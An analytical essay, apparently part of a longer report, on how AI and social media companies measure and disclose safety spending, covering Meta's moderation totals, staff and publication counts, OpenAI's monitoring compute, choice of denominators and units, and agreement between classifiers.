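The strongest reason to count content moderation as safety spending is that it deals with harm that happens every day. A chatbot may talk to a suicidal teenager, produce sexual images of a child or write a convincing message for a fraudster. Preventing this makes an AI system safer in the ordinary sense of the word. At least one developer, Cohere, also treats some of this work as part of frontier safety. Its safety policy, one of twelve that METR compared, covers child sexual exploitation, while most of the others deal mainly with weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control.

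The opposing argument is that moderation is a normal cost of running a service for the public. Banks look for fraud and newspapers delete abusive comments, and neither would describe this as work on catastrophic risk. Moderation spending also grows with the number of users, so it can make up most of the total. If a company spends $200 million on moderation and $20 million on preventing catastrophes, halving its spending on catastrophes would reduce the total by less than 5%.

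Both arguments are sound, and they support reporting separate totals. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child has good reason to care about moderation, while an official worried about biological weapons needs a figure that excludes most moderation spending. The history of social media shows the risk of a company publishing only the combined figure.

Facebook's *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* (September 2021) announced that the company had 40,000 people working on "safety and security" and had invested more than $13 billion in this area since 2016. It also listed the removal of covert influence operations and hate speech and the blocking of 3 billion fake accounts, but gave no spending figure for any of them. *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts* (Wagner, 2021) reported that the 40,000 included outside contractors who moderate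 content. Some of this work clearly served the company's own interests, since advertisers don't want to pay to reach fake accounts.

Meta, as the company is now called, has since used similar totals to answer different concerns. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in written testimony for a Senate hearing on child safety that the company had around 40,000 people in this work and had invested over $20 billion since 2016, including about $5 billion in the last year (Zuckerberg, 2024). Meta's *Preventing election interference* cites the same $20 billion and 40,000 people in connection with elections. When the Philippine government complained about misinformation in 2026, the company replied that it had around 40,000 people and had invested over $30 billion in the last decade, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *Meta tells Philippine gov’t it has 40,000 people and $30B fighting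 misinformation*. Meta did not say in any of these answers how much went to children, elections or misinformation.

The totals are also hard to reconcile. From September 2021 to January 2024, the published total rose by about $7 billion. If $5 billion of that came in the last twelve months, only about $2 billion is left for the sixteen months before. Rounding may explain this, since the totals are given as "more than" or "over" a figure. A larger discrepancy appeared in October 2024, when the company's head of public policy in Canada told a parliamentary committee that it had invested "more than $50 billion" since 2016 (openparliament.ca, 2024), $20 billion more than the company claimed in 2026. The official may have misspoken, but outsiders have no breakdown to check the figure against.

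At the 2024 hearing, Senator Dick Durbin blamed social media companies for "their failures to adequately invest in trust and safety" (Fortune, 2024). Hours earlier, lawmakers had released internal emails showing that Zuckerberg declined a 2021 proposal to hire 45 people to work on children's well-being (Michigan Public, 2024). Those hires would have added about 0.1% to a staff of 40,000. If each had cost $300,000 a year, the total would have been $13.5 million, less than 0.3% of the $5 billion that Zuckerberg mentioned. The company may have had others doing similar work, so the emails don't prove that it spent too little on children, but they do show that a company can report a very large total and still refuse to fund a small team for the purpose senators were asking about.

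Comparing Meta with other companies is no easier. At an earlier Senate hearing, the committee chairman asked Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Twitter how many employees worked full-time on trust and safety. Only Twitter gave a number, 2,200, and TechCrunch noted that it was unclear whether those employees also did other work. According to the NZ Herald, TikTok's chief executive told the 2024 hearing that his company expected to invest more than $2 billion in trust and safety that year. Meta's figure was higher, at $5 billion, but it also covers security, and the two companies differ in size.

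Meta publishes results separately from spending in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, which estimates how common prohibited content is. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which the company attributes to its use of language models to close gaps in enforcement. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which it attributes to world events. As with classifiers, a company may get better results from cheaper tools, or worse results for reasons unrelated to its budget.

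These results come from the company itself, and outsiders dispute them. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that critics believe some technology companies have cut moderation partly to save on computing. Meta replied that its data showed hate speech had remained stable. Separate annual spending figures for each kind of harm would show where a company had made cuts, though they couldn't settle that argument.

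An AI developer could therefore report the money and staff it devoted to child protection, self-harm, fraud and weapons separately for a single year. A senator who asked about children would then get the child protection figure.

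## How the choice of definition changes the reported share

Published estimates of the share AI companies devote to safety range from about 3% to about 20%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what people counted as safety and the total they divided it by, so the company with the highest figure doesn't necessarily do the most safety work.

### Counting people

Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, produced the count of 373 safety staff in Mint's March 2026 column. It searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Safety staff make up about 3.4% of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000. Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

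Glass.ai used a broad definition of safety that included people who work on alignment, keep AI tools secure, or stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. It also looked for safety workers among people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting faults. Many bounty participants are self-employed, and counting them as safety staff but not as employees makes the share slightly too high.

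The search probably missed some safety staff too, since an engineer's public profile may not mention safety. Every 110 people it missed would add about one percentage point to the share. If it found only half of the safety staff, the true share would be 6.8%. The column describes the count as a rough approximation and doesn't mention anyone else classifying the same profiles to check it.

Even a perfect headcount would give everyone's work equal weight. According to the column, one person was the main author of Anthropic's constitution, an 84-page set of moral guidelines for its model Claude. In a headcount, that person counts the same as a fellow who spends three months on a minor experiment.

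### Counting publications

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counts published research instead. Its author collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. The author used a language model, Gemini-Flash-3, to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. A publication counted as safety research if its safety probability rounded to 1. The author then fitted a curve to each company's results to show how its safety share changed over time.

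The rounding matters because there are three categories. If the model gives a title a 45% chance of being about safety, 30% of being about capabilities and 25% of being about something else, the publication counts as non-safety even though safety is the most likely topic. If ten titles each have a 40% chance of being about safety, none of them counts, although about four are probably about safety. Adding the probabilities would avoid this error.

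The safety share fell clearly for Anthropic, rose for OpenAI and rose slightly for Google DeepMind. This surprised the author, because people who work on AI safety generally consider Anthropic the most committed of the three. One explanation in the article is that Anthropic's safety research held steady while its product teams started to publish more. Anthropic also publishes many of its safety results on a separate alignment blog, which the count seems to have missed.

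Small samples add to the uncertainty. OpenAI's 59 posts cover 2016 to 2025, or about six a year, so changing the label on one post could move an average year's share by 17 percentage points. The article doesn't compare the model's labels with human readers' labels, or labels based on titles with labels based on full texts.

A bigger problem is that companies don't publish a representative sample of their research. Suppose a company has 10 safety projects and 90 others. It publishes 8 of the safety projects so that other developers can use the results, but only 12 of the others, because the rest would help competitors. Safety then makes up 40% of its publications but only 10% of its projects. Google DeepMind may have the opposite problem, since it publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with its main language models. That work lowers safety's share of its papers, even if its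 language-model teams devote as much effort to safety as their competitors do.

Delaney and co-authors mapped AI companies' published safety papers in 2024. Such a map can show which safety problems companies study, but calculating a safety share also requires counting the companies' other papers.

### OpenAI's monitoring and its shift of compute

The 20% at the top of the range is the extra compute OpenAI uses for a precaution, monitoring its models. Constantin (2026) reported the figure in August in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, after the company introduced new monitoring. This figure is relative to the compute used for the monitored work, whereas OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% was a share of all the compute it had secured.

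OpenAI requires the monitoring when models at least as capable as its Sol model use software tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. In August it extended the requirement to every use of the stronger Astra model with tools. Every 100 units of compute spent on monitored work require another 20 for monitoring, so if the monitored work takes 30% of the company's compute, the monitoring takes another 6%. Even if OpenAI monitored all its work, monitoring would take 20 of every 120 units, or 16.7% of all compute.

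A September 2026 interview in MIT Technology Review gives a second OpenAI figure, a shift of 5 to 10% of compute to safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) had earlier described the company pausing some of its training and moving resources towards safety, which fits with this figure. Safety's total share depends on how much compute it had before the shift. If it had 3%, it would now have 8 to 13%, and if it had 10%, it would now have 15 to 20%. If the shift includes the new monitoring, running more monitors could account for most of the increase without any new safety research.

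A company can also move compute away from its most capable models without spending it on safety. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reported that OpenAI's restrictions cut the allocation of chips to Astra-class models by 59.2% and raised the allocation to other models by 17.2%, while the total barely changed. If the total stayed exactly the same, Astra-class models' share of these chips fell from about 22.5% to 9.2%, so about 13% of the chips moved to less capable models. Running a less capable model may be safer, but people could have used those chips for any kind of work.

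The table compares these figures with Anthropic's 6%, which rests on the company's own classification of its computing jobs by main purpose.

| Published figure | Numerator | Denominator | Unit | Date | Who classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | People in safety roles | Employees of four companies | Staff | March 2026 | Glass.ai, from public sources |
| A trend for each of three companies | Posts and papers about safety | All the posts and papers collected | Publications | January 2026 | Gemini-Flash-3, from titles |
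| 6% | Anthropic's safety work | Its compute for AI research | Compute | One week in July 2026 | Anthropic |
| About 20% | OpenAI's new monitoring | The work it monitors | Compute | August 2026 | OpenAI |
| 5 to 10% | Compute that OpenAI moved to safety | OpenAI's compute | Compute | September 2026 | OpenAI |

### A worked example

Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposed reports with an imaginary company. It uses 64% of its compute for capability research and development (R&D), 19% for serving customers, and 2% for customer use that later feeds into training. Safeguard classifiers and non-capability R&D each use 4%, and the remaining 7% is idle.

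Converting this into safety shares takes two assumptions that Dean and Larsen do not make. The first is that all non-capability R&D is safety research, which is generous because some of it could be about products. The second is that a tenth of capability R&D, or 6.4% of all compute, is dual-purpose.

| What the company counts as safety | Share of all compute | Share of compute in use | Share of R&D compute |
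|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule, research only | 4% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| The same, plus safeguard classifiers | 8% | 8.6% | 5.9% |
| The same, plus dual-purpose work at half weight | 11.2% | 12.0% | 10.6% |
| The same, plus all dual-purpose work | 14.4% | 15.5% | 15.3% |

The figures in the table range from 4% to 15.5%, although the company uses its chips the same way in every row. The second row may be a better version of the strict rule than the first. Classifiers that look for misuse do little to make a model more capable, so the rule gives no reason to exclude them unless the company is measuring only research.

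The last column excludes the classifiers because they aren't R&D. A company that counted them as safety work but still divided by R&D compute alone would report 14.4 points out of 68, or 21.2%. It could then claim to devote more than a fifth of its compute to safety, when the actual share under the same definition is 14.4%.

The main-purpose rule gives either 8% or 14.4% of all compute, depending on whether the dual-purpose work is mainly for capability or for safety. Nobody could apply the extra-cost method, because the disclosure doesn't include a baseline.

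The result depends heavily on how much capability R&D the company calls dual-purpose. If it counts its classifiers, the share of all compute is:

safety share = 8% + 64% × *d* × *w*

Here *d* is the fraction of capability R&D that is dual-purpose, and *w* is the weight the company gives this work. At full weight, the share is 14.4% if *d* is 10% and 27.2% if *d* is 30%. If the company called a little over 29% of its capability R&D dual-purpose and counted it in full, it could, without changing any experiments, say that safety took the third of its R&D compute that Bengio and colleagues asked for.

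It is also unclear where evaluations are counted. They belong to internal inference, a category that Dean and Larsen's example doesn't show, so they are presumably somewhere in the two R&D figures. A company that published such a chart would need to state where it counted them.

Dean and Larsen also give an illustrative compute breakdown for a company that has slowed its capability research, with 20% going to capability R&D and 51% to customers. If non-capability R&D stayed at 4% of all compute, its share of R&D compute would still nearly triple, from 5.9% to 16.7% (4/24).

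### The effect of the denominator

Companies' spending figures show how much difference the choice of definition makes in practice. Epoch AI divided the spending of three AI companies into R&D compute, other compute, staff and other costs. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from financial documents they published before listing their shares in January 2026. Those for Anthropic come from press reports, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative.

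| Type of spending (millions of dollars) | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | Included with staff | 86 | 48 |
| **Total** | **9,700** | **314** | **312** |

If each company used 5% of its R&D compute for safety and spent nothing else on it, safety would make up 4.8% of all compute at Z.ai, 3.9% at MiniMax and 3.0% at Anthropic. The shares differ because Anthropic spent much more of its compute budget on serving customers. As a share of total spending, safety would be 2.9% at Z.ai, 2.3% at MiniMax and 2.1% at Anthropic. A ranking by share of all compute would put Z.ai first, even though all three used the same share of R&D compute for safety.

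The denominator can also change over time within one company. Anthropic published its accounts in an IPO filing on 26 October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew much faster, from $1.16 billion to $16.3 billion.

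The filing gives no direct figure for research compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimated it for the first half of 2026 by subtracting two amounts from total compute spending: $2.38 billion for serving customers and up to $640 million for free access to Claude. That left at least $5.93 billion, or 66% of the total, for training, research and internal use. The same calculation for the first half of 2025 leaves about $1.20 billion, or 52%.

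Gan calculates from the same accounts that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending doesn't go to serving paying customers. The two percentages are consistent because Gan's includes compute for people who use Claude for free. Anyone who reports a share of "research" compute therefore has to decide whether to include free users, most of whom aren't taking part in research.

The next table uses a hypothetical 6% safety share of the compute for training, research and internal use in both half-years. It is an illustration, not an estimate of Anthropic's safety spending, because the company's published 6% covers only one week in July 2026 and it may define research more narrowly.

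| Measure of safety compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $72 million | $356 million |
| Share of compute for training, research and internal use | 6% | 6% |
| Share of all compute | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Share of operating costs | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Share of revenue | 6.2% | 2.2% |

In this illustration, safety spending grows nearly fivefold. A supporter of the company could cite that increase, or the rise from 3.1% to 4.0% of all compute. A critic could cite the fact that safety spending fell by almost two-thirds as a share of revenue. Both would be right, but the share of revenue fell because sales grew so quickly, and it is weak evidence of how the company chose to use its chips.

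Operating costs here are revenue plus the operating loss, which was $693 million in the first half of 2026. The net loss was $80.7 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* explains that $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge, mainly reflecting the rise in Anthropic's own value. The company's loans and similar instruments can be exchanged for its shares, so the liability grows as the shares gain value. If an analyst counted every charge in the net loss as spending, safety's share of the total in the illustration would fall from 2.1% to about 0.4%. Epoch AI excludes charges like this from its totals, which is sensible when calculating safety's share because nobody could have spent that money on research.

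The denominator could also be the compute a company has ordered. The Indian Express cites a New York Times tally of Anthropic's compute agreements, some of them conditional, worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade. A fifth of that total is about $161 billion, compared with about $1.8 billion for a fifth of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026. A company that promises a fifth of the compute it has "secured", as OpenAI did in 2023, would need to specify whether it means chips already in use or chips it has contracts to receive.

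### Compute, staff and money

Even with a settled definition of safety, a company gets different shares from compute, staff and money. Its share of money is partly an average of the other two, weighted by how much it spends on each:

safety share of spending = (*k* × R&D compute cost + *h* × staff cost) ÷ total spending

In this formula, *k* is safety's share of R&D compute spending, and *h* is its share of staff costs. The formula leaves out smaller items, such as payments to outside testers. If Z.ai had devoted 5% of its R&D compute and 15% of its staff costs to safety, it would have spent about $20 million on safety, or 6.4% of its total spending. The same percentages at MiniMax would give $14.3 million, or 4.6%. MiniMax's share would be lower because R&D compute and staff made up a smaller share of its total spending.

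Differences in pay also make safety's share of staff differ from its share of money. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 work on safety. If the safety staff cost $400,000 each and the other 900 cost $800,000 each, safety accounts for 10% of the staff but only 5.3% of the staff budget. The gap might reverse at a company with senior safety researchers and many junior sales staff.

Staff and compute also grow at different rates. In Gan's scenario, a company's installed compute doubles every six months, so safety research with a constant 5% share has four times as much compute after a year. The number of researchers may not change, but each can run far more experiments. A company that announced the amount of compute instead of the share would seem to have quadrupled its commitment to safety. In a sense it would have, but it would also have quadrupled the compute for capability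 research.

Compute has several possible units. The simplest is chip-hours, but newer chips do more work per hour, and companies use a mix of chips. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Dean and Larsen therefore propose converting all chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100, and publishing the conversion ratios.

Differences in speed and price between chips could change the safety share considerably. If safety researchers use 100,000 hours on old chips and capability researchers use 900,000 hours on new ones, safety gets 10% of the chip-hours. If a new chip does three times as much work per hour, safety gets 100,000 of 2.8 million equivalent hours, or 3.6%. If the company pays twice as much per hour for the new chips, safety gets 5.3% of the money. A company that gives its safety teams older chips would therefore report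 the highest safety share by using raw chip-hours.

Money may be the most useful unit for comparing safety with a company's other work, because it can cover salaries, chips and outside contracts. Compute is better for showing whether safety researchers can run large experiments.

### Agreement between classifiers

Even after a company settles the denominator and the unit, its share could change if someone else sorted its projects. The staff and publication counts each relied on one classifier, Glass.ai or Gemini-Flash-3, and Anthropic and OpenAI sorted their own work. The usual way to test a classification is to have two people or systems sort the same items separately and compare the results.

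Because safety projects are rare, two reviewers can agree on most jobs and report the same safety share while disagreeing about which jobs are safety work. Suppose they sort the same 1,000 equally large computing jobs, and each labels 40 as safety work, but only 20 jobs are on both lists. Both report a safety share of 4%. They agree on those 20 jobs and on the 940 that neither chose, or 96% of the total. But they agree on only a third of the 60 jobs that at least one of them labeled as safety work.

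Statisticians often use a measure called Cohen's kappa to allow for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two reviewers who each labeled 4% of jobs as safety at random would agree about 92.3% of the time, because both would label most jobs non-safety. If they actually agree on 96% of jobs, kappa is 0.48, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A company that published only the 96% would make its classification look much more reliable than it was.

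Classification mistakes also affect the reported share unevenly. In Dean and Larsen's example, capability R&D uses 16 times as much compute as non-capability R&D. If a reviewer wrongly labels 5% of the capability work as safety, the strict share of all compute rises from 4% to 7.2%. If the reviewer instead labels 5% of the safety work as capability, the share falls only to 3.8%. A reviewer who makes both mistakes at the same rate will therefore tend to overstate the safety share.

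A company that used both AI and human reviewers, as Dean and Larsen propose, could test their agreement by having both label the same sample of jobs without seeing each other's labels. The sample should include extra jobs near the boundary, since the reviewers will easily agree on clear cases such as a customer's request for a recipe. Showing them the code and data as well as the project description would also help, because if both relied on a manager's claim that a project was about safety, they could agree and both be wrong.
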